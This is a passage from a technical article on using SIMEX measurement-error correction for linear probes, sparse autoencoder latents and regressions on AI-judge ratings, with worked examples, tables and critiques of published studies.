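Before estimating the noise covariance matrix, the researcher should subtract any constant shift, as with ratings from different prompts. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer pairs of texts than activations, the estimated matrix assigns zero noise to some combinations of activations.

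### Added noise as a ridge penalty

The penalty in ridge regression is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and adding noise to the inputs has almost the same effect. If the noise has variance σ_U² in every activation and is independent across them, the squared error of a probe with weights b, averaged over the added noise, is

Σ_i (Y_i − b·W_i)² + nζσ_U²‖b‖²,

where n is the number of items and ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term is a ridge penalty of size nζσ_U². The noise already in the activations acts as a penalty too, which *Least Squares with Error in Variables* (2021) describes as implicit regularisation that a correction has to estimate and subtract. At ζ = −1 the added penalty is −nσ_U². It rewards large weights by just enough to cancel the implicit penalty.

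Negative penalties have appeared in statistics for other reasons. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) finds that the best ridge penalty can be negative when noise has already shrunk the weights too far. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) traces the idea to total least squares, an older method for noisy inputs that Golub and Van Loan described as "deregularizing".

As with a single noisy input, a linear probe doesn't need the simulation. Let S_W be the observed covariance matrix of the activations and s the list of their covariances with the outcome. The exact correction is

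corrected weights = (S_W − Σ_U)⁻¹ s.

Logistic probes still need it, but the linear formula shows where their extrapolation can fail.

### When the curve has a pole

Let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of Σ_U⁻¹S_W. Each one belongs to a particular combination of activations and equals the total variance of that combination divided by its noise variance. The part of the probe's weights that belongs to this combination follows the curve

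c_j/(μ_j + ζ),

where c_j is a constant. If μ_j is above 1, the curve reaches c_j/(μ_j − 1) at ζ = −1 without incident. If μ_j is below 1, the denominator hits zero at ζ = −μ_j, before the extrapolation gets to −1. The curve goes to infinity there (a pole) and returns with the opposite sign. All the μ_j exceed 1 exactly when S_W − Σ_U is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive.

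The quadratic extrapolant does not reveal this problem. The table shows estimates of the second weight in the example for several assumed noise variances. The second input has an observed variance of 0.5, of which 0.25 is noise. The naive weight is 0.50, and the true weight is 1.

| Assumed noise variance | Pole at ζ = | Exact correction | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
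| 0.4 | −1.25 | 2.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | −0.83 | −2.50 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.09 |

When the assumed noise variance is 0.6, which is larger than the activation's variance, the quadratic extrapolation returns 0.96, and a researcher who saw only that number would have no reason to doubt it.

An assumed Σ_U can look reasonable for each activation separately but be impossible for the activations together. Suppose two activations both have an observed variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the researcher assumes independent noise with a variance of 0.2 in each. Each activation then has a reasonable reliability of 0.8. But the eigenvalues of S_W − Σ_U are 1.7 and −0.1, and the implied correlation between the true activations is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the assumption must be wrong. Most likely the two activations share some of their noise, and Σ_U needs a positive covariance between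 them.

A pole can also appear when Σ_U is correct, because small samples make the smallest eigenvalues of S_W too small. For p uncorrelated activations with equal variances, the smallest sample eigenvalue is about (1 − √(p/n))² times the true one. With 1,000 activations and 10,000 items, that factor is 0.47, so the correction works only if each activation has a reliability above 0.53. With 100,000 items, the threshold falls to 0.19. If there are more activations than items and every combination of activations contains noise, the correction always fails. As *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) explains, S_W has no variance in some directions when activations outnumber items, and subtracting Σ_U can make many eigenvalues negative.

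Before running SIMEX, a researcher should therefore compute the eigenvalues of Σ_U⁻¹S_W, or those of S_W − Σ_U if Σ_U has no inverse. An eigenvalue μ of Σ_U⁻¹S_W barely above 1 is also a warning, because the exact correction multiplies the naive weight on the corresponding combination by μ/(μ − 1). This factor is 21 when μ is 1.05, so a small error in S_W or Σ_U can change the result greatly.

If the check fails, the researcher can first look for a missing covariance in Σ_U. More items may also help. If neither works, the researcher can restrict the probe to combinations with μ well above 1 and accept that the data can't determine the other weights. *CoCoLasso for High-dimensional Error-in-variables Regression* (2015) instead replaces the failed matrix with the nearest one that has no negative eigenvalues. This makes the problem solvable but doesn't recover information lost to noise.

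*Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) proposes a different eigenvalue check, which compares the gap between the eigenvalues of the activations' second-moment matrix with the error in estimating that matrix. In synthetic data, the check predicted when probes became unstable. However, noise that is equally large in every direction adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the gaps unchanged, so a probe could pass this check with its direction 17 degrees off.

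### Extrapolating several weights at once

Shaw and Shepherd found little work on SIMEX with several noisy variables, and they note that the errors have to be simulated jointly and that the right extrapolant is hard to derive. They also say it is unclear how much the covariances between the errors matter. For linear regression, the formulas above show how much, since they use the whole matrix Σ_U. *Bias in multivariable Mendelian randomization studies due to measurement error on exposures* (2022) rejects SIMEX on the grounds that each noisy variable would need its own noise level. One level is enough if it multiplies the whole of Σ_U, but the concern about deriving the extrapolant is justified.

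Each weight is a sum of curves of the form c_j/(μ_j + ζ), one for each combination of activations. The rational extrapolant is exact for one such curve, not for a sum. Take two true features with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, independent noise of variance 0.5 in each, and true weights of 1 and 0. The second weight behaves as follows:

| ζ | −1 (truth) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
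| Second weight | 0 | 0.159 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.159 | 0.153 |

On a plot, noise appears to hardly affect this weight, because almost all of the drop to zero happens at noise levels that nobody can simulate. The quadratic extrapolation lowers the weight only from 0.159 to 0.135, and the rational curve can't fit the points because it has no hump.

The sum and difference of the two weights are much easier to extrapolate. Each follows a single rational curve, 1.6/(2.1 + 0.5ζ) for the sum and 0.4/(0.9 + 0.5ζ) for the difference, so extrapolating them and converting back to the individual weights gives exactly 1 and 0. In general, the researcher should extrapolate the weight vector's components along the eigenvectors that belong to the μ_j. With a logistic probe, the curves for these components are only approximately rational, but they should still be easier to extrapolate than the raw weights.

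### Probes that already have a penalty

Suppose the researcher trains the probe with a ridge penalty of nλ‖b‖² and keeps λ the same at every noise level. The exact curve then leads to

(Σ_X + λI)⁻¹ Σ_X β,

where I is the identity matrix. These are the weights that ridge regression would have produced from clean activations. SIMEX removes the shrinkage that came from the noise and leaves the shrinkage that came from the penalty, which turns the direction in the same way. If λ happens to equal σ_U², the two penalties cancel and the "corrected" probe is just the ordinary naive one. In the first example, with λ = 0.25, the weights start at (0.89, 0.33), which is 24 degrees off, and end at (0.94, 0.50), still 17 degrees off.

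The penalty protects against poles because the eigenvalues of S_W − Σ_U now only have to be above −λ. A researcher who needs a penalty for this should report it with the result, which depends on it. Choosing λ again by cross-validation at each noise level makes the curve reflect changes in the penalty as well as in the noise, and the formula no longer gives the value the curve extrapolates to.

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. SIMEX undoes this, because a feature whose weight is zero in most of the noisy copies needs only a few non-zero values to get a non-zero extrapolated weight. Nghiem and Potgieter (2018), in *Simulation—Selection—Extrapolation*, solve this with SIMSELEX, which runs a lasso on every noisy copy and averages the weights at each noise level, as usual. It then fits quadratic curves for all the features at once,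 with a penalty that sets a feature's whole curve to zero unless the feature contributes enough. Only the remaining features are extrapolated, using new curves fitted without that penalty.

In the later version of the paper, Nghiem and Potgieter tested SIMSELEX on 500 simulated datasets per setting. Each had 300 items and between 500 and 2,000 features, of which only five affected the outcome. The features had a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.15 or 0.30. These are the results for linear regression with 2,000 features and the larger noise, where the error is the root-mean-square distance between the estimated and true weights:

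| Method | Error in the weights | Irrelevant features selected |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso on noise-free features | 0.10 | 1.56 |
| Naive lasso | 1.17 | 1.89 |
| Corrected lasso | 0.64 | 5.42 |
| SIMSELEX | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SIMSELEX more than halved the naive estimator's error and selected almost no irrelevant features. The results barely changed when the noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The quadratic extrapolant consistently gave smaller errors than the rational one.

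SIMSELEX performed less well with logistic regression, which is closer to how researchers train most probes. In the same setting, it reduced the error from 3.02 to 2.77 but missed 1.76 of the five relevant features on average, compared with 1.23 for the naive lasso. Setting every weight to zero would have given an error of 3.45, and even the lasso on noise-free features had an error of 2.65. With 300 items, most of the error came from the small sample and the penalty, so correcting for noise could not remove it.

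Nghiem and Potgieter also analysed 144 kidney tumours, 53 of which had relapsed, with measurements of 2,074 genes. Ordinary SIMEX kept 1,699 genes, the naive lasso 26 and SIMSELEX 4. Nobody knows which genes matter here, so SIMSELEX's short list isn't evidence that it is accurate. Its coefficients were also suspiciously large, at 3 to 11 times the naive ones. Every gene had an estimated reliability above 0.5, so the exact correction in a linear regression on one gene would at most double the coefficient. Correlations between genes could explain some of the difference, as could the lasso penalty, which SIMSELEX chooses separately for every noisy copy.

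### Does the error of a sparse autoencoder behave like noise?

SIMSELEX assumes that only a few features matter. This is rarely true of raw activations, but it might be true of the features computed by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE's encoder converts an activation vector into thousands of numbers called latents, most of which are zero for any given word. Its decoder then reconstructs the vector by adding up the few directions in a large dictionary that match the nonzero latents. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept.

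The reconstruction is imperfect, so a probe trained on reconstructions has noisy inputs. Unusually, the researcher also has the original activations and can measure the error exactly. This makes the probe a good test of whether errors in learned features look like the Gaussian draws that SIMEX adds, although correcting it doesn't require SIMEX, since it could be trained on the originals.

An early result suggested that SAE reconstruction errors don't behave like random noise. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated an experiment that replaces a model's activations with their SAE reconstructions and measures how much its next-word predictions change. The reconstructions changed the predictions far more than random vectors at the same distance from the original activations did. But the random directions were drawn uniformly, while real activations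 vary more in some directions than in others. When they drew the random directions from a distribution with the covariance of real activations, most of the gap disappeared, though the result varied by layer.

This is evidence against using independent noise of the same size in every activation for SIMEX. Equal noise in every direction turned the example probe by 17 degrees, while noise with a covariance proportional to Σ_X wouldn't turn it at all. The experiment doesn't show that covariance-matched draws imitate the real error well in other respects, since two kinds of error can disturb the predictions equally and still be related to the activations in different ways.

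Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that relationship directly on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used linear regression to predict the SAE's error from the original activation. Depending on the SAE, this explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, whereas under classical error it would explain none. If we write the reconstruction as W = AX + U, where A is a matrix and U is the unpredictable part, SIMEX with the correct covariance of U gives (Aᵀ)⁻¹β instead of β. This is the matrix version of the β/b result for compressed scores. Unless A just scales every direction by the same factor, the corrected probe still points in the wrong direction.

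Some of this predictability is expected because an SAE's reconstructions, like a probe's scores, should vary less than their target. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstructions were about 10% too short. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports almost no shrinkage for the same family of SAEs, Gemma Scope, but it measures shrinkage by whether rescaling the reconstructions would bring them closer to the activations. Both findings can be true because a calibrated reconstruction that explains 80% of the variance is typically √0.8, or about 0.89, times as long as the original, yet rescaling would not bring it closer. This pattern is characteristic of Berkson error, at least on average over all directions, so a researcher who gave SIMEX the mean squared reconstruction error would overcorrect.

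Uniform shrinkage alone can't explain the predictable part of the error, because that part would then have pointed in the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues suggest that SAEs fail to learn some large subspaces. An SAE that misses a subspace omits variables, and adding noise does not reproduce that omission.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* found that SAEs trained only on medical text explained 15% to 20% more variance in such text than Gemma Scope did, and left a smaller error. That error was also harder to predict linearly, which brings it closer to meeting one requirement of the classical model. An error covariance measured for one SAE or one kind of text may therefore not suit another.

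The size of the error is even more predictable than its direction. In Engels and colleagues' data, a linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error, so a single Σ_U is too large for some tokens (words or parts of words) and too small for others. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a standard SAE produced reconstructions 9.5 times as long as the input for the quarter of tokens with the largest activations, but did as well as an improved design on the rest. An average error covariance for this SAE would mostly describe its errors on that quarter.

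*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in an image classifier. The SAE uses a different set of latents for each image, so the errors don't stay in any fixed subspace, even among images of the same class. One could replace the Gaussian draws with actual errors from other items, which would have the right overall covariance and shape but would still be unrelated to the activations they were added to.

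### When latents are the inputs

Researchers more often use the latents themselves as regressors, and the reconstruction error is a poor measure of the noise in those latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct the same simple data perfectly. Suppose all the activations lie along one direction, v. An SAE can represent them with two dictionary directions tilted equally from v to opposite sides, because the sideways parts cancel when it adds the two in equal amounts. Any tilt smaller than a right angle works, so two such SAEs can have almost unrelated dictionaries. The reconstruction error variance is zero for all of these SAEs, but at most one of them can have latents that match the true feature.

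Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean more accurate latents. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that picks dictionary directions one at a time. The reconstruction error fell by 15% to 25%, so the original encoder's choice of latents had caused part of the error. But in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that SAEs trained with a matching-pursuit encoder can improve their reconstructions by exploiting overlap between features, without learning the true features.

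Gaussian noise also has the wrong distribution for latents. Adding it directly to the latents makes nearly all of them non-zero. Adding it earlier, before the encoder selects which latents to keep, changes the selection. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), only 29% of the 256 latents selected in a noisy pass were among the 256 that the same network ranked highest without noise. That noise was far larger than the gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped, so milder noise would change the selection less. The errors would still take the form of latents switching on and off, whatever the size of the noise.

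The best-studied error of this kind is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured in the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A latent that seems to detect words starting with S may not activate on a particular S-word, because a more specific latent for that word also encodes its first letter. The SAE then needs one fewer active latent. Absorption is more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

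Suppose a concept with an effect of β is present in 10% of all tokens, and its latent (treated as on or off) misses the 3% of all tokens where the concept appears in one particular word. Regressing on this latent alone gives a naive slope of 0.97β, because misses bias the slope little when a feature is rare. The latent has a variance of 0.065, and the error W − X has a variance of 0.029. Given that error variance, SIMEX would return 1.75β with the exact extrapolation curve.

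Including the specific word's latent in the regression corrects the general latent's coefficient to β, but it also gives the specific latent a coefficient of β, even if the word has no effect beyond the concept it belongs to. Misclassification SIMEX would not fix this, because it flips labels at random and these misses always involve the same word. Adding the two latents would fix it, if the researcher knew which latent had absorbed the concept.

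Work in 2026 has concentrated on preventing absorption during training. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes absorption to words that often occur together, and reduces it by masking parts of the text to break up those patterns. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty on redundant latents and also describes partial absorption, in which the specific latent carries only a fraction of the concept. The error in the general latent then depends on which other latents are active. In both accounts the error is related to the other regressors, which violates the classical assumption that it is not.

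SAE features are unstable across seeds, as Barez and colleagues note, so retraining an SAE with another seed doesn't supply replicates of a latent. Synthetic data is a better way to study the errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark generates artificial activations from known features, with realistic correlations and hierarchies. The standard version, described in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), has 16,384 features and matches each latent to the true feature it correlates with best. A researcher could calculate W − X for every matched latent, test whether that error is related to X and to the other latents, and then run SIMEX on an invented outcome with known coefficients.

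## Judging published corrections

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used SIMEX to correct a probe's direction or the coefficients of a regression on reward-model scores. The closest examples are papers that correct regressions on the output of classifiers and judges. Most of them report coefficients before and after correction, so readers can check the corrections with the formulas in earlier sections.

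Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, use a score that resembles a probe's to measure attitudes such as commitment to a goal in posts by 177,829 users of Keep, a Chinese fitness app. To define an axis, they average the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of words like "persist" and subtract the average for words like "quit". A text's score is the projection of its average word vector onto this axis. They then test whether the scores predict how long users exercise later. Applying SIMEX to a regression like this would correct the coefficient on the score but leave the axis unchanged. Some of the error also differs from the Gaussian noise that SIMEX adds. Words missing from the vocabulary count as zeros in the average, so a text with 30% unknown words gets a score 30% closer to zero, and the amount of this compression varies between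 texts.

### How hard the simulations were

In 2018, Yang, Adomavicius and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, brought SIMEX to regressors that come from machine-learning models. They had found 13 recent studies that put a classifier's output into a regression, only six of which reported how accurate the classifier was. To show the consequences, they simulated 5,000 observations from

Y = 1 + 2X₁ + 3X₂ + 0.5X₃ + ε,

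where X₁ is standard normal, X₂ equals 1 in 30% of cases, X₃ is uniform between −10 and 10, and ε has a standard deviation of 0.5. They added classical error to X₁ and corrected its coefficient with quadratic SIMEX. They did the same for several other models, including logistic regression and its close relative, probit regression. The true coefficient is 2 throughout.

| Standard deviation of the error | Linear: naive | Linear: SIMEX | Logistic: naive | Logistic: SIMEX | Probit: naive | Probit: SIMEX |
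|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.970 | 1.992 | 1.954 | 1.988 | 1.903 | 1.960 |
| 0.3 | 1.833 | 1.998 | 1.748 | 1.999 | 1.567 | 1.878 |
| 0.5 | 1.595 | 1.946 | 1.453 | 1.910 | 1.155 | 1.591 |

SIMEX did well in the linear and logistic models, but the test was easy because X₁ had a reliability of 0.8 even with the largest error. At that reliability, quadratic extrapolation recovers 97% of a linear coefficient. At a reliability of 0.5, it would have recovered 75%.

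The three regressors were also unrelated to one another, so in the linear model the error in X₁ could not bias the other coefficients. Real regressors usually are related. A later paper on the same problem, *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020), suggests that the coefficients of accurately measured covariates are unbiased if those covariates are independent of the measurement error. The earlier example with response length shows that the covariates must also be unrelated to the true feature.

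### When the predictions are compressed

Yang and colleagues also simulated a model that understates differences, with W = 1 + 0.5X₁ + e. The naive coefficient is then too large, and ordinary SIMEX makes it larger still. They propose rescaling the predictions first, as described earlier. The results for the linear model were:

| Standard deviation of e | Naive | SIMEX | SIMEX after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
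| 0.1 | 3.827 | 3.985 | 1.997 |
| 0.3 | 2.903 | 3.739 | 1.866 |
| 0.5 | 1.941 | 2.922 | 1.456 |

Without error, the estimate was 1.995. In the last row, the naive coefficient is almost right because compression and noise happen to cancel, and rescaled SIMEX is further off. The quadratic extrapolant explains this error better than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that error correction cannot resolve the bias in such cases. Dividing the score by 0.5 doubles the standard deviation of the error to 1, so the rescaled score has a reliability of 0.5. The quadratic should then return about 1.5, close to the reported estimate. The rational extrapolant would return 2 in a large sample.

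In another of their simulations, the error in X₁ had a correlation of 0.5 with X₃, much as a judge's error might correlate with length. They write that SIMEX corrected both coefficients, but they print only the one on X₁, which rose from 1.667 to 2.057. The coefficient on X₃ must have moved further from its true value of 0.5. With these variances, it equals 0.5 minus 0.043 times the coefficient on X₁ at every noise level, so SIMEX would have lowered it from 0.43 to 0.41.

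### Misclassification and three real datasets

For yes/no features, Yang and colleagues flipped values of X₂ so that a simulated classifier got 80% of each class right. This lowered the coefficient from 2.988 to a naive estimate of 1.596, which MC-SIMEX raised to 2.557. The exact correction for a single yes/no regressor would have done better. With 30% true 1s, the naive slope should be 0.535 times the true one, so dividing 1.596 by 0.535 gives a corrected value of 2.98. When the classifier got only 60% of the 0s and 50% of the 1s right, the naive coefficient was 0.282 and MC-SIMEX raised it to only 0.756.

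They then turned to three real datasets in which they knew the true feature:

- TripAdvisor: whether the sentiment of a restaurant review predicts "helpful" votes. Star ratings supplied the true sentiment.
- Facebook: whether the sentiment of a post on a company's page predicts the number of comments. Five paid workers labelled each post.
- Crowdfunding: whether an organiser's age predicts the share of the funding goal raised. Microsoft's face-recognition service guessed ages from profile pictures, and the organisers had reported their real ages.

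The table shows their linear regressions. The age correction includes the rescaling step.

| Coefficient | With true values | With predictions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor, sentiment | −0.0693 | −0.0463 | −0.0684 |
| TripAdvisor, text length | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.728 |
| Facebook, sentiment | −0.736 | −0.479 | −0.713 |
| Facebook, text length | 0.584 | 0.618 | 0.547 |
| Crowdfunding, age | −0.0035 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

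MC-SIMEX recovered both sentiment coefficients almost perfectly, but it moved the text-length coefficient further from the truth in both datasets, which Yang and colleagues don't discuss. The same happened in their logistic and Poisson versions. The corrected length coefficients are only about one standard error from the truth, so the misses could be due to chance. The classifiers could also have made different mistakes on long and short texts, which MC-SIMEX doesn't account for because it flips labels without regard to length. This is a concern for anyone using the method to find out whether length matters.

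The age correction failed, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the severity of the error. The predicted ages followed 18.78 + 0.36 × true age, with a residual standard deviation of 9.96 years, and their correlation with the true ages was only 0.33. These figures imply that regressing true age on predicted age gives a slope of about 0.30, so the naive coefficient should have been about −0.0011, ignoring the controls. The observed coefficient was 0.0003, with a standard error of 0.0009. That is about 1.5 standard errors from the expected value, so chance could easily have produced the wrong sign.

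The published correction understates this uncertainty. After rescaling, the age score has a reliability of about 0.11, so its coefficient needs to be multiplied by about 9. Quadratic SIMEX can't multiply it by more than 1.82. The corrected coefficient is 0.0002 with a reported standard error of 0.0005, which is seven standard errors from the true value. Dividing the naive coefficient by 0.30 instead gives 0.001 with a standard error of 0.003. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether age matters, but its confidence interval contains the true value.

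### Taking the error variance from a test set

Yang and colleagues recommend SIMEX partly because it needs only the error variance or the error rates, which researchers can calculate by comparing predictions with true values on a test set. This is good advice for yes/no features, as long as the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the main data as in the test set.

The advice is risky for continuous scores because people usually report the root mean squared error, which overstated the noise for the calibrated probe. The age data are an extreme case. The root mean squared error was 14.14 years, so the mean squared error was 200, while the variance of the predicted ages was only about 111. If a researcher entered 14.14 as the standard deviation of the error, the noise variance given to SIMEX would exceed the total variance of the scores, and the exact correction would reverse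 the sign of the coefficient.

The rescaling step avoids this. Yang and colleagues present it as a remedy for systematic error, but checking the slope of W on X every time is safer.

### Whether a separate model's errors can be differential

Yang and colleagues argue in a footnote that misclassification by a machine-learning model is unlikely to be differential, because the prediction depends only on the true value and the model, and the model is usually separate from whatever produces the outcome.

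This argument is flawed because a classifier's input is a text or a picture rather than the true value, and anything in that input that misleads the classifier can also affect the outcome. The Perspective API had nothing to do with the comments that TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied, but its errors were still related to the outcome. The argument is weaker still when one judge rates both the predictor and the outcome, or when a probe is applied to the activations of the model whose behaviour is the outcome.

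The claim seems to hold for the TripAdvisor data. The classifier was correct for 93% of the reviews it labeled positive and 74% of those it labeled negative. If its errors were unrelated to the outcome, the naive slope should be 0.93 + 0.74 − 1 = 0.67 times the true one, ignoring the controls. The predicted slope is therefore −0.0464, and the observed slope was −0.0463.

Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers test a correction on their own labelled data. The researchers run the planned regression on the labelled sample twice, once with the true values and once with the predictions, and check whether correcting the second result brings it closer to the first. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the true coefficient precisely. In the crowdfunding data, 410 labelled cases gave a coefficient of −0.0020 with a standard error of 0.0018, which is too imprecise to tell a good correction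 from a bad one.

### Seven ratings from one judge

Ivey and colleagues used SIMEX to check their ranking of the characteristics that make an interview answer useful. GPT-5.4 had rated 16,940 answers from 1 to 3 on each of seven characteristics, including clarity, and from 1 to 5 on the outcome, which was how much the answer contributed to the study's findings. The concern was that clarity might have seemed unimportant only because its ratings were noisy.

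They used Krippendorff's alpha as the reliability of each rating, presumably the alpha between GPT-5.4 and the median of three human raters on 100 answers. They added normal noise to the seven ratings and used 500 bootstrap samples for the standard errors. The table compares their results with those from dividing each naive coefficient by its alpha.

| Characteristic | Alpha | Naive | Naive ÷ alpha | SIMEX |
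|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the research question | 0.690 | 0.922 | 1.34 | 1.320 |
| Personal meaning | 0.868 | 0.210 | 0.24 | 0.210 |
| Specificity | 0.789 | 0.097 | 0.12 | 0.080 |
| Spontaneity | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Relevance to the question asked | 0.764 | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.040 |
| Makes sense out of context | 0.679 | 0.030 | 0.04 | −0.013 |
| Clarity | 0.606 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.011 |

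Ivey and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the original regression, and this is true of their main claims, since relevance to the research question is still by far the strongest predictor and clarity is still insignificant. But the number of significant predictors, including response length, drops from seven to four. Spontaneity loses almost all of its effect, probably because the naive regression attributed some of relevance's effect to it. Dividing each coefficient by its own reliability would not have revealed this loss, because it can only make coefficients larger.

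For relevance, SIMEX and simple division nearly agree, but this is probably a coincidence. The other regressors explain about 38% of the variance in the relevance ratings. If 31% of the total variance is noise, only about half of the variance that the other regressors leave unexplained is signal. If the other ratings are treated as error-free, an exact correction would double the coefficient to about 1.8, while quadratic extrapolation would raise it to about 1.4. The published 1.32 therefore seems to come from a quadratic extrapolant, although the paper's description gives neither the extrapolant nor the noise levels.

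Correcting seven noisy regressors at once is unusual. *Scalar-on-function regression with measurement error in the functional regressors* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, SIMEX has not yet been extended to several noisy covariates, which overlooks a 2003 Stata command by Hardin and colleagues that handled two. But Shaw and Shepherd knew of no readily available SIMEX software for their own example, a study of weight gain in pregnancy with up to 18 noisy covariates and a noisy outcome. Ivey and colleagues don't mention any correlation between the errors in the seven ratings, but their error analysis suggests there was one. Of the 40 cases they examined where GPT-5.4 and the human raters disagreed most, 10 were short replies such as "mm-hmm", which GPT-5.4 rated lower than people did on most characteristics.

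The alphas may also be too high for the full dataset. Ivey and colleagues chose the 100 answers so that every rating was equally common, which gives each characteristic a wide spread. In the full dataset, clarity's variance was only about a quarter of personal meaning's, judging by the ratio of standardised to raw coefficients. If GPT-5.4's errors are as large in the full dataset as in the balanced sample, clarity's reliability there is well below 0.606, and SIMEX corrected for too little noise.

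The most serious problem is that GPT-5.4 rated both the characteristics and the outcome, so its errors in the two could be correlated. If we take the alphas as reliabilities and ignore errors in the other regressors, correlated errors alone could not produce the naive coefficient for relevance, because the correlation would have to be about 1.2. For personal meaning, a correlation of about 0.44 would be enough, and a single judge's errors could easily correlate that strongly. Both thresholds drop if the reliabilities are lower in the full dataset.

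There is good evidence that relevance to the research question is the strongest of these predictors. The evidence for which predictor comes second is much weaker, and the evidence that clarity has no effect depends on a reliability estimate that may be wrong. Ivey and colleagues also relabelled the whole dataset with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with two rewordings of the GPT-5.4 prompts, and relevance was the strongest predictor every time. But each rerun again used the same model to rate both the outcome and the characteristics. They could run a better test with the labels they already have by regressing Gemini's outcome ratings on GPT-5.4's ratings of the characteristics.

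### Dividing by a reliability

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, August 2026) estimates how much people's use of a language model grows when its quality improves. It uses synthetic data on 100,000 users, so the true effects are known. A user's exposure to quality is the model's average quality across tasks, weighted by how much of each task the user did in the first seven weeks. These weights are noisy measures of what people use the model for. Tribbia estimates their reliability as 0.861, the average correlation between the early weights and later ones.

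The main estimate, for the number of days on which people used the model, was 0.876. Dividing by 0.861 gives 1.017, very close to the true value of 1. Tribbia calls this a first-order approximation and names SIMEX and regression calibration as more formal treatments. The same division did worse on the other two outcomes (the first row uses a slightly different naive estimate):

| Outcome | Truth | Naive | Divided by 0.861 |
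|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.007 |
| Risk of leaving | −0.600 | −0.817 | −0.949 |
| Session duration | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.459 |

Tribbia attributes the session-duration result to error in the weights that behaves like Berkson error, which doesn't bias a linear regression. This is plausible, but it undermines the main result. The regressor is the same in all three rows, so its error can't be classical for active days and Berkson for session duration. Tribbia suggests that the logistic model for active days can shrink a coefficient even under Berkson error. If so, there is no particular reason for the shrinkage to equal the reliability, and the match at 1.017 is partly luck.

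SIMEX would not have fixed this, because with the same reliability it would also have raised the session-duration coefficient to about 0.46, as the division did. The reliability also describes the task weights, but the regressor is an average of quality scores that uses those weights, so its reliability may differ.

### Knowing the direction of the bias

Sometimes a researcher can draw a conclusion without correcting anything. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied when a language model adopts a wrong answer from a tool or a user. The last digit of a multiplication product is easy to check, and they wanted to know whether models check it. If so, models should be more willing to adopt wrong answers whose last digit is right.

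The difficulty is that models also find such answers more plausible to begin with. Kawada and Kellis therefore control for support, the log-probability that the model gave the answer before anyone suggested it. Support is a noisy measure, so the control is incomplete. For a linear regression with classical error, they derive

coefficient on support = λα
coefficient on last digit = β + α(1 − λ)g,

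where α and β are the true coefficients, λ is the attenuation factor, and g is how much more true support the answers with the right last digit have. This is the same leak that gave response length a false coefficient in the first section. They also prove that the direction of the bias is the same in logistic regression if support and its error are normally distributed within each group of answers.

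Both α and g are positive here, so the bias is upward. Measurement error therefore can't be masking a large positive effect in Llama-3.1-70B, whose last-digit coefficient was just 0.039. The estimates for two Gemma models, 0.94 and 1.41, are harder to interpret because bias could account for much of them. The fitted coefficients on support ranged from 0.066 to 0.270, and g ranged from 3.65 to 6.47. With middling values of 0.15 for the fitted coefficient, 5 for g and 0.5 for λ, the true α is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 and the bias is 0.3 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.75.

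The size of λ is uncertain. Kawada and Kellis estimated how well the log-probability tracks true support by comparing it with how often the model gave the same answer in each half of 48 sampled responses. The two halves correlated at 0.976 or more, so they largely determine what the estimate treats as true support. Some of the apparent error in the log-probability may therefore be a real difference between two ways of measuring support. Their argument about direction still holds, because it needs only the signs of α and g and the assumption that the error is classical.

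The same reasoning applies to the reward-model example, where noise in the quality ratings pushed the length coefficient upward. A naive length coefficient of zero or below is therefore evidence that the reward model does not favour length, even without an estimate of σ_U².

### What to report

A paper that uses SIMEX should state:

- what counts as the true feature, and the units of the score
- the error variance, how the researchers estimated it, on how many items, and whether those items resemble the main data
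- the slopes of X on W and of W on X, if a validation sample exists, and whether the errors are related to the outcome or the other regressors
- whether the same judge, base model or training data lies behind both the regressor and the outcome
- the noise levels, the number of copies and the extrapolant, with the results from at least one other extrapolant
- the covariance of the added noise, if several regressors are noisy
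- the naive and corrected coefficients for every regressor, including the error-free ones
- whether the standard errors include the uncertainty in the error variance, and how the coefficients change over its plausible range

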